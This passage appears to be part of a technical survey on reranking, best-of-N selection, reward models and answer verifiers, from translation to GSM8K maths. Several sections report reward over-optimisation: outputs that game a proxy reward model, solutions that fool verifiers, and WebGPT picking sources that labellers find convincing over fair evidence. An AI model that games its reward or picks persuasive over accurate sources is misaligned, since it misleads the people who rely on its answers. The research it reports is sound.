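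risk(y) = Σ P(y′) × L(y, y′), summed over every y′ on the list.

The system returns the candidate with the lowest risk. Here is a made-up list of three, where the loss is the number of words to insert, delete or replace:

| Candidate | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the door | 0.4 | 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Please close the door | 0.3 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 |
| Please close that door | 0.3 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 |

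The first candidate is the most probable, but the second wins because it is close to both of the others.

If the loss is 0 when two candidates are identical and 1 when they differ, the risk becomes 1 − P(y), so the system returns the most probable candidate, as an ordinary decoder tries to. Majority voting uses the same loss but compares only the final answers of worked solutions. With equal weight on each sample, the risk of an answer is the share of samples with a different answer. In the kennel example, where four samples gave 56, 147, 56 and 49, the risk is 0.5 for 56 and 0.75 for each of the others, so the system returns 56.

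*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that majority voting is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. This explains why voting on reasoning problems works better with random samples than with beam search output. Random samples appear in proportion to the model's probabilities, so counting them estimates those probabilities fairly, whereas counting beam search candidates does not. The paper also describes a translation method that keeps only the candidates a reranker scores highest and then runs minimum Bayes risk decoding among them. Cobbe and colleagues did nearly the same thing when they let only the verifier's highest-scoring solutions vote.

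In 2004, Kumar and Byrne got small gains by choosing from lists of 1,000 translations using four losses, each matched to a way of scoring translations. Choosing by BLEU raised BLEU from 31.2 to 31.5, a gain equal to the width of the 70% confidence interval. Only the loss matched to a word-error measure that ignores word order improved its own score by clearly more than the interval. Choosing by a loss based on grammatical structure improved the structural score but lowered BLEU to 30.7.

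### When a better search gave worse translations

Neural networks became the main approach to machine translation in the 2010s. Neural systems normally used beam search, which keeps the k most probable partial translations, according to the model, after each word. A larger k takes more computation and finds more probable translations, which in older systems were usually better too.

With neural models, a larger beam often didn't improve translation. According to *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), the best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian, and quality fell beyond it, mainly because the translations got shorter. Dividing each translation's score by its length moved the best size to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still dropped after that. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that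 in English-to-French tests, the share of outputs that copied the source rose from 2.6% with a beam of 1 to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find a model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. These translations scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search with a beam of 10. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

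An empty translation can be the most probable output partly because a translation's probability is the product of its word probabilities. Each is below 1, so every extra word lowers the product, while an empty translation's probability is just the probability of stopping immediately. A well-calibrated model would make that probability so low that the length effect wouldn't matter, but these models did not. Ordinary beam search worked because it failed to find the empty translation. Even with a beam of 100, it missed the most probable translation more than half the time.

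This is over-optimization with the generator's own probability as the score, and it is a good reason to bring in a different judge. Noisy-channel reranking uses two more models. One estimates how probable the source sentence x is given the translation y, and the other how natural y is as a sentence in its own language. The version in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2016) is

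score(y) = log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y) + γ log p(y) + η × length(y),

with the weights λ, γ and η tuned for BLEU on separate data. An empty translation should do badly on the second term, because it gives the backward model nothing to reconstruct the source from.

Some systems reranked with many models. The one in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) scored 50 candidates for each sentence with 11 forward translation models, 10 backward ones and 2 language models, a total of 1,150 scorings.

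### A trained neural reranker

In *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021) trained a neural network that, much like a verifier, read the source sentence and one candidate translation and returned a single score. They took 50 candidates for each sentence, rescaled their BLEU scores to run from 0 to 1, and converted these to target probabilities using a softmax with a temperature. The reranker learned to match these targets, so it had to learn how good each candidate was relative to the others.

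Overfitting was the main danger, since a list of 50 candidates yields one training update where ordinary translation training gets one for every word. Lee and colleagues therefore started from a network already trained on text in 100 languages, and added training sentences whose source side a machine had translated. These are the BLEU scores on the test sets:

| | German to English | English to German | English to Tamil | Russian to English |
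|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 27.7 | 26.6 | 6.0 | 34.3 |
| Noisy-channel reranking | 30.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 36.8 |
| Trained reranker | 31.5 | 29.0 | 6.4 | 37.1 |
| Both | 31.8 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 37.3 |
| Perfect selection | 37.4 | 35.9 | 9.5 | 47.0 |

The trained reranker roughly matched the noisy-channel method with about half the extra computation. Combining the two closed about 40% of the gap to perfect selection in German-to-English translation, though the score for perfect selection is inflated in the same way as the first column of Och and colleagues' table. Reranking could do little where the generator was poor, as in Tamil. Human raters compared the combined system with beam search on 750 German-to-English translations. They preferred the combined system on 149 sentences and beam search on 82, a clear difference. The split between the combined system and noisy-channel reranking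 was 123 to 108, which could easily be chance.

Much of the gain probably came from the pretraining and the extra data. *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking* (2022) describes a reranker made by training the translation model itself to predict BLEU, with no new data or parameters. The reranker was clearly better than average word probability at ordering the whole list, but its first choices were only slightly better.

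By then translation researchers were also selecting with learned metrics, which are models trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Bertsch and colleagues report that selecting with a metric raises scores on that metric more than on any other, and that errors the metric misses remain in the output. Selection with COMET, a popular learned metric, produced more mistakes in names and numbers because COMET was barely sensitive to them. In a 2023 experiment they cite, people did not prefer the settings with the highest metric score.

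### How the old rerankers differ from verifiers

| | Rerankers in speech, parsing and translation | The GSM8K verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Likeness to a human transcript, parse or translation | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Candidates | Usually the top of a search, often nearly identical | Separate random samples |
| Typical N | 20 in speech, about 27 in parsing, 1,000 and later 50 in translation | 100, with tests beyond 400 |
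| Computation | A cost to keep down | A quantity to vary |

The training signal matters most. BLEU measures translation quality only roughly, and a reranker that learned to predict it perfectly would also learn its faults. The label for a maths solution depends only on whether its answer matches the key, so it does not penalise a good solution for unusual wording.

The candidates in speech recognition and translation tend to be less varied than independent samples of a worked solution, which can take quite different routes. All eight sentences on Chow and Schwartz's sample list are variations on one command, and candidates that survive a beam search often share most of their words. Adding more such candidates adds few new chances of including a correct one, which helps explain the slow growth in the second column of Och and colleagues' table.

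The two traditions differ in their reasons for choosing N rather than in list size, since translation researchers already used 1,000 candidates in 2004. Ostendorf and colleagues stopped at 20 because the list almost always contained the right sentence by then, and Och and colleagues stopped at 1,000 to limit the computation their slower features required. Neural translation gave researchers a further reason not to increase computation, because the most obvious way of doing so made the output worse. Cobbe and colleagues measured the effect of the number of samples, raising it until accuracy fell.

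## Experiments with reward models trained on human preferences

Translation rerankers learned from similarity to a reference translation, and the GSM8K verifier learned from an answer key. Some tasks have neither, such as summarizing a long Reddit post, which can be done well in many ways, or explaining why certain words count as "bad". For these tasks, researchers ask people which of two outputs is better, train a reward model on the choices, and use its scores to pick among samples. The early experiments used generators that are long obsolete, but they still offer useful comparisons between selecting samples by score and training the generator on that score.

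### Turning comparisons into a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the method that most later work follows. A person reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better one. The reward model reads the post and one summary and gives a single number, r. Training adjusts the model so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

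The difference between two scores is the logit (the logarithm of the odds) of the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. A difference of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. For each comparison, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picked A and 1.31 when the person picked B.

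Only differences between reward model scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

Best-of-N can use a reward model's scores with no further training. It depends only on how the scores rank the outputs, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but that training a generator with it can give a worse result than training with a less accurate reward model.

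Human choices are noisy. On a set of summary pairs, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the labellers they hired 77% of the time. The larger, 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller about 70% of the time, roughly as often as two labellers agreed with each other.

### Stories and summaries

*Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models* (Nichols, Gao and Gomez, 2020) presents a game in which a person and a program take turns adding a sentence to a story. The program generated its sentences with GPT-2, fine-tuned on amateur fiction. At each of the program's turns, a paid worker chose among ten continuations, one of which was a string of random words included to catch careless workers. A second copy of GPT-2 was trained to predict the workers' choices.

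On 1,000 choices from new stories, this ranker's top choice matched the worker's 23.3% of the time, against 10% for a random guess. Matching is a strict test, because several continuations are often equally good. When other workers judged whether single continuations were acceptable, they accepted 33.9% of those from the original GPT-2, 39.8% of those from the model after the extra training, and 62% of the ranker's picks. The last figure comes from only 100 picks, but the gap is too large to be chance. If each of the nine real candidates independently had a 39.8% chance of being acceptable, at least one would be acceptable 99% of the time, so the ranker probably missed many good sentences.

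Nichols and colleagues argued that ranking is practical because the number of samples can be adjusted to the available computation, whereas a larger generator needs more memory.

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N mainly to compare scoring methods. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from a generator with 1.3 billion parameters, used each method to select the best, and asked labellers to compare the selected summaries with human-written ones. One method was ROUGE, which, like BLEU in translation, measures overlap with a reference text. Human approval peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the three reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from a generator trained without human feedback, but only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on the better summaries from a generator trained with it.

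The reward models also had quirks. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The smaller model usually gave a summary a higher score if it ended with "What should I do?", even when the post came from a forum for embarrassing stories rather than requests for advice. Picking the highest-scoring summary from thousands of samples tends to select for such features.

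The study's clearest evidence of over-optimisation in human ratings comes from reinforcement learning rather than best-of-N. Stiennon and colleagues trained several generators against an early reward model, varying the penalty for drifting from the original generator. Labellers preferred the lightly optimised summaries to the original generator's. With heavier optimisation, their ratings fell while the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising, until higher predicted ratings went with worse summaries. The worst summaries were long and odd but still gave the gist of the post.

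Best-of-N and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality when their average reward scores were equal. Reinforcement learning had moved the generator further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, and it took about 320 GPU-days for the larger generator.

Later versions of the reward model were also trained on comparisons that included summaries selected by best-of-N, with N from 8 to 512. Their training data therefore contained some of the summaries that selection tends to favour, which may be one reason they degraded less under selection than the fixed ROUGE formula.

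### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to questions that need a paragraph-long answer, most of them from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model reads a description of the current page and issues a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer based on the passages it quoted.

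The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and first trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, using about 16,000 to train the reward model and the rest for evaluation. The reward model's input was the question, the answer and the quoted passages. A tie counted as a 50% preference.

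From there the researchers tried two ways to use the reward model. One was best-of-N, with 4, 16 or 64 answers from the imitation-trained model. The other was reinforcement learning on the same scores, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, people's preferences were:

| Answers from | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
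| Best-of-64 | The human demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | The highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Best-of-64 | One answer from the imitation-trained model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning | One answer from the imitation-trained model | 58% |

Converted to score differences (log-odds), 68% is 0.75 and 58% is 0.32, so selection improved the score more than twice as much as training did. Using both together was hardly better than selection alone. The 56% figure is notable because a model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them more than half the time.

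Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the advantage of selection:

- Best-of-64 uses more computation on each question.
- Web browsing is unpredictable, and 64 attempts can visit many more sites and then judge with hindsight what they found.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers produced by imitation and selection, so it may have been harder for selection to exploit than for reinforcement learning.
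- Reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, and selection has almost none.

They also attributed the small gain from the combination to two causes. Both methods optimize the same imperfect score, and reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves selection with less to choose from.

The extra computation makes this comparison uneven, and the researchers did find reinforcement learning useful when computation per question was limited. The comparison also depended heavily on the baseline, because careful tuning of the imitation-trained model closed much of the initial gap between it and the reinforcement-learning model.

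They then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more samples. Instead of collecting thousands of human judgments, they used a second reward model, trained on separate data, which predicted human preferences well as long as no reinforcement learning was involved. It was nearly always efficient to spend some computation on selection, but not a lot. The efficient combinations they chose were best-of-4 for the model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for 13 billion and best-of-64 for 175 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters grew 230-fold and N only 16-fold, so most of a growing budget went to the larger model.

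### A model in place of the people

Human judgments are too expensive to plot a full curve of quality against N, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then optimised a generator against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they could compute for any answer at almost no cost.

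Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. The average gold score, measured from the original generator's average, closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast over-optimization reduces the gain. Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy.

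The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.74 at six samples, reaches its peak of 1.0 at about 147, and falls to 0.66 at 60,000. So the first few samples bring most of the benefit, and the decline is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000, where they held up.

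Larger proxies did better. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data improved results substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference.

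Making the generator larger did not make over-optimization worse. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The researchers had expected a stronger generator to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two. The methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. WebGPT found the reverse, so neither study is enough to conclude that one method is better in general.

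Gao and colleagues connected the two coefficients to different forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, both with bell-shaped distributions and an average of zero. The expected gold score of a selected answer is then

proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. This noise alone can't make the expected gold score fall, however, because a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. The fall must come from the proxy failing on unusual answers. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training data but is false of the very long answers that heavy optimisation finds. Gao and colleagues thought that this noise lowers α and that failures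 on unusual answers account for most of β.

### How far to select, and what helps

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale to see how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tested best-of-N with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

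They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which every possible answer has a bell-shaped gold score with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K passes the logarithmic term, more optimisation cannot help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are good. Adding data also brings only slow gains. If every answer were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the second limit by only 37%.

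In the experiments, the peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain log M fitted almost as well, so the data do not settle the exact formula, but they do rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

Choosing N well is therefore important, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for doing so, called HedgeTune. The paper compares over-optimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. HedgeTune takes a batch of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, and solves for the N at which the average true score stops rising. The true scores could come from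 a much more expensive judge. The early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues doesn't need true scores.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true score has at most one turning point as N grows. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the only good answers lie between the 85th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and in the top 0.01%. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 5% of the time at N = 1, 16% at N = 7, 1% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 10,000. The theorem does hold if true quality, plotted against the proxy score, has at most one turning point, which is a reasonable guess for many reward models.

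Another remedy is to select less greedily. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ hardly favours high scores, while a very large λ amounts to ordinary best-of-N. In a test where Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for its top 5% of answers, a well-chosen λ raised the true score by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more samples. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four softer settings on models that control robots, with N = 75. The benefit was modest, and no setting was best for both task completion and safety across every type of scoring error.

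*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that plain best-of-N has the best possible win rate when N is well tuned, and proposes a version that is safer when N is poorly tuned. The new version limits how far selection can move from the original generator. It behaves roughly like best-of-N up to a chosen limit, and extra samples beyond that do no harm.

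*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) scores answers with several reward models instead of one. This can help only where the models make different mistakes. If they all learned to favour long answers from the same labellers, their average score will favour long answers too.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

A gold model makes over-optimization easy to measure, but its scores only stand in for human judgments. Gao and colleagues noted that their set-up captures the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that models judge more consistently than people do. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences to future work, so the over-optimization curves measured with gold models may not hold unchanged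 for human judgments.

A different weakness of human judgments is that people can prefer a wrong answer. Nakano and colleagues wanted to measure how often WebGPT made things up, but labellers struggled to spot subtle errors, so the researchers had the model quote its sources. It is much easier to check whether a passage supports a claim than to check the claim itself, but a passage can support a false claim. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, the best-of-64 system quoted an unreliable source and answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers warned that their method rewards a model for picking references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references do not reflect the evidence fairly.

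On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, people judged 75% of the best system's answers to be true, and 54% to be both true and informative. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's but lower than those for humans. They do not separate the improvement due to selection from the improvement due to having a browser.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested whether a reward model trained on people's rankings of chat answers picks correct answers. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, and checked the reward model's choices against answer keys. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. A long, orderly solution halved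 David's amount instead of Sarah's and answered 50, yet it scored near the top. On another problem, the reward model ranked a short, correct solution 976th out of 1,000.

Their remedy, which they call caution, trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is large on unusual answers, so subtracting a multiple of that error from the score penalises answers that the reward model may not judge reliably. Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K questions and then also tried it on two harder sets. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512:

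| | Reward model alone | Caution penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

Some of the improvement may come from formatting rather than reasoning. The questions asked for the final number in a specified format, the wrong laundry solution did not follow that format, and the penalty favours typical-looking answers. Even so, combining the penalty with the reward model helped only on GSM8K. On both harder sets, accuracy was higher without the preference score.

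## Experiments with verifiers trained on final answers

In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier from an answer key, whereas the reward model in the laundry example learned from people's preferences. Later papers usually compare new verifiers with theirs. Cobbe and colleagues present the verifier as a method that scales better than ordinary training, and they make no safety argument for it.

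### The GSM8K experiment

GSM8K holds about 8,500 word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Hired writers wrote the problems and explained their solutions in ordinary sentences. Other workers then solved the problems, and the researchers fixed or discarded any whose answers differed. A second check on a smaller set still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems.

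The baseline was GPT-3 fine-tuned on the written solutions. Accuracy improved slowly with model size. Extrapolating, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning would need a model with 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. But *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) starts from a model with 0.6 billion parameters that, after reinforcement learning on the training problems, solves 82% of the test problems with a single sample.

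To build their verifier, the OpenAI researchers first trained a generator for only two epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 20 for the baseline. They stopped early because longer training improves a single answer but makes the samples more alike. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one guess rose for most of 100 epochs. The share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs, then fell much more sharply than accuracy on one guess did.

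The generator's 100 solutions to each training problem gave the verifier 750,000 labelled examples, on which it trained for one epoch.

The verifier scores a solution after every token. Each token is labeled 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training penalty is the squared difference between score and label. Suppose 30 of the 100 samples for a problem are right. The samples look much alike after the first word, so a score of about 0.3 gives the lowest average penalty there. At later tokens, the best score is the probability that the generator will finish correctly from that point.

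A verifier that scored only finished solutions learned faster at first than one that scored every token, but it soon began to overfit and ended up performing worse. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token discourages a verifier from simply memorising final answers. The verifier that scored only finished solutions reached a similar level once they added dropout, randomly switching off a fifth of certain signals in the network during training.

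They also kept training the verifier to write solutions. This joint objective adds the usual penalty for mispredicting the next word to the verifier's penalty, weighting the two equally and using equal amounts of data for each. Since the model's samples outnumber the human-written solutions 100 to 1, each human-written solution is repeated 100 times. The joint objective beat training on the labels alone, presumably because a model that knows how solutions normally read is better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

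### What verification added

On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain from verification to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, if the arithmetic per token is proportional to the number of parameters, generating 100 solutions with the small model and scoring them with the small verifier takes about seven times as much computation as generating one solution with the large model.

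With a generator and a verifier of 175 billion parameters each, the system solved 55% of the problems on a test. OpenAI gave the same test to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%.

Verification did not improve on fine-tuning when the training set was small. All the correct samples for a problem share one final answer, so a verifier can label the training samples correctly by memorising that answer, which doesn't help on new problems. Cobbe and colleagues think that a verifier trained on few problems memorises answers faster than it learns to recognise sound reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to overtake fine-tuning.

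The paper's "Test Time Compute" section reports that, with the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of samples per problem increased to 400, then started to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", which a longer search is more likely to find (the contest between extreme scores described earlier). They used 100 samples elsewhere because that captured most of the benefit.

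With 100 samples, letting the verifier's three to five top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer worked best. With 3,200 samples, the best number was about 30. Voting protects against a single wrong solution with a very high score, which can win only if other top-ranked solutions share its answer. The best share of samples to let vote fell from 3–5% to about 1%, so even at 3,200 samples the result depended heavily on the verifier's ranking.

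### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Researchers call solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning false positives, meaning that the error is in the label, not in the verifier's judgment. In the kennel problem, a solution might work out one Bulldog's weekly food, 3 × 7 = 21, and then multiply by 7 again by mistake. The result, 147, matches the answer key, so the solution is labeled "correct". Such labels can also make the verifier look wrong when it is right. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct answer that the verifier rejected, which counts as the verifier's error when researchers grade it by the answer key.

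Li, Lin and colleagues had master's students check solutions to 200 GSM8K problems for *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022). Every solution with a correct final answer was also correct at every step. The researchers had picked 100 problems on which three solutions all reached the right answer and 100 on which all three reached a wrong one. The first 100 were probably easy problems, where lucky answers are rarest, so the check is weak evidence about hard problems.

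The students found unnecessary steps in 40% of correct solutions drawn at random, against 31% of the correct solutions the verifier ranked highest. Nobody had labelled unnecessary steps, but the verifier had apparently learned that brevity is a sign of correctness. In Korman's experiment, on GSM8K problems where the 32 sampled solutions included both right and wrong answers, the shortest solution was right 69.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a random choice.

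Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Since a verifier far smaller than its generator still worked well, they suggested that verifiers may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than thorough checking. This suggestion fits poorly with OpenAI's announcement, which described a model trained "to recognize its mistakes".

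The size experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A larger generator raises coverage and the share of correct samples, so it would probably have done better even if both verifiers had checked every step. The result does show that useful selection takes less ability than writing the solutions, which could be because verifiers rely on coarse cues or because checking is easier than solving.

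### A ranker that shares the generator's network

*Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin et al., 2021) presented a similar method a month before OpenAI's GSM8K paper, which describes it as concurrent work. The model turns a word problem into a formula. For example, it should produce 25 × 12 / 20 for "12 workers finish a project in 25 days; how many are needed to finish in 20?" Beam search proposes ten formulas, and a ranker chooses one. The same network is trained to generate and rank formulas, whereas OpenAI used separate networks to prevent the generator from overfitting.

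The researchers trained the ranker on formulas from the generator and on copies of the correct formula with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or two swapped operands. They made a new set every epoch. When they instead drew the candidates at random from other formulas in the training data, accuracy was 75.2%, worse than with no ranker. Like the rerankers in parsing and translation, this one had to train on the kind of mistakes it would be used to rank.

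On Math23K, a Chinese dataset of math problems, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.4%. Joint training alone raised the generator's accuracy to 83.4%, and reranking its ten formulas added the other 2.0 points. The improvement grew with the length of the formula, from 0.6 points for one operation to 7.9 for three and 10.6 for four. Longer formulas leave more room for small mistakes, which a ranker can catch.

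### Voting as the baseline

Both of these papers compare their verifiers mainly with a model's single best guess. Majority voting is a harder test, since it also uses many samples and needs no training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write 40 solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common final answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, with only eight worked examples in the prompt as guidance.

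Their table compares this with OpenAI's results of 35% for the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model and 55% for the same model with a verifier. The verifier added 20 points, while voting added 18 to a different model that started 21 points higher. Because the models differed, we can't rank the methods by these gains, but the gain from voting shows that extra samples can help substantially without a trained verifier.

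Voting works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. Most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. Choosing the solution to which the generator gave the highest probability helped far less. Weighting the votes by those probabilities, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its correct and incorrect solutions. Wang and colleagues note that this explains why earlier researchers had trained separate rerankers.

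A verifier can also weight the votes. For each final answer, Li and colleagues add up the verifier's scores for all the solutions that reach it, and return the answer with the largest total:

total(a) = Σ score(i), summed over every solution i whose final answer is a.

In the kennel example, 56 gets 0.22 + 0.31 = 0.53, 49 gets 0.08 and 147 gets 0.88, so the system returns 147. If the verifier had given the correct solution 0.50, that solution would still have had the highest individual score, but 147 would have lost the weighted vote to 56.

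The experiment compared voting, a verifier alone, and the two combined on the same 100 samples per problem, generated by GPT-3 models of increasing strength. The verifier was much smaller than the generators and was trained on solutions to 1,000 problems. On GSM8K, the verifier alone beat voting with the weakest generator, 27.0% to 21.3%, but did worse with the strongest, 65.9% to 80.0%. Combining the two beat voting with every generator, by 9.3 points for the weakest and 2.3 for the strongest.

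A study of open models from 2023 and 2024 shows the same decline. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, trained verifiers on each generator's internal activations, using correct answers as labels. The table gives their GSM8K results below those for the GPT-3 models:

| Generator | Voting | With a trained verifier | Gain in points | Share of voting's errors removed |
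|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3% | 30.6% | 9.3 | 12% |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3% | 68.9% | 7.6 | 20% |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0% | 82.3% | 2.3 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.8% | 61.2% | 17.4 | 31% |
| Llama-8B | 76.0% | 83.2% | 7.3 | 30% |
| Qwen-7B | 89.5% | 92.1% | 2.7 | 25% |

The verifier's percentage-point gain over voting shrinks as the generator improves, because a better generator leaves fewer errors to remove. The share of voting's errors that the verifier removes, shown in the last column, has no such trend and ranges from a tenth to a third. The open-model figures may slightly overstate the verifier's advantage, because those samples were deliberately varied only at the first word, and voting works best on independent random samples.

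The 2026 study mainly aimed to train verifiers without labels. Its method, LoVer, trains the verifier to follow three rules: "this is a true answer" and "this is a false answer" must get opposite verdicts, solutions with the same final answer must get the same score, and exactly one final answer can be right. LoVer reached 53.1%, 80.0% and 91.4% on the three open models, so training with the answer key added 8 points for the weakest model and less than 1 for the strongest. The second rule also means that LoVer ignores whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound.

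Voting fails badly when the generator keeps making the same mistake. In the CLUTRR benchmark, the model must work out how two characters in a short story are related. With the strongest GPT-3 model in Li and colleagues' tests, voting scored 43.8% on CLUTRR and the verifier scored 95.9%. Part of that gap probably comes from training data, since the verifier had learned from 1,000 labelled questions and the generator saw only a few examples in its prompt.

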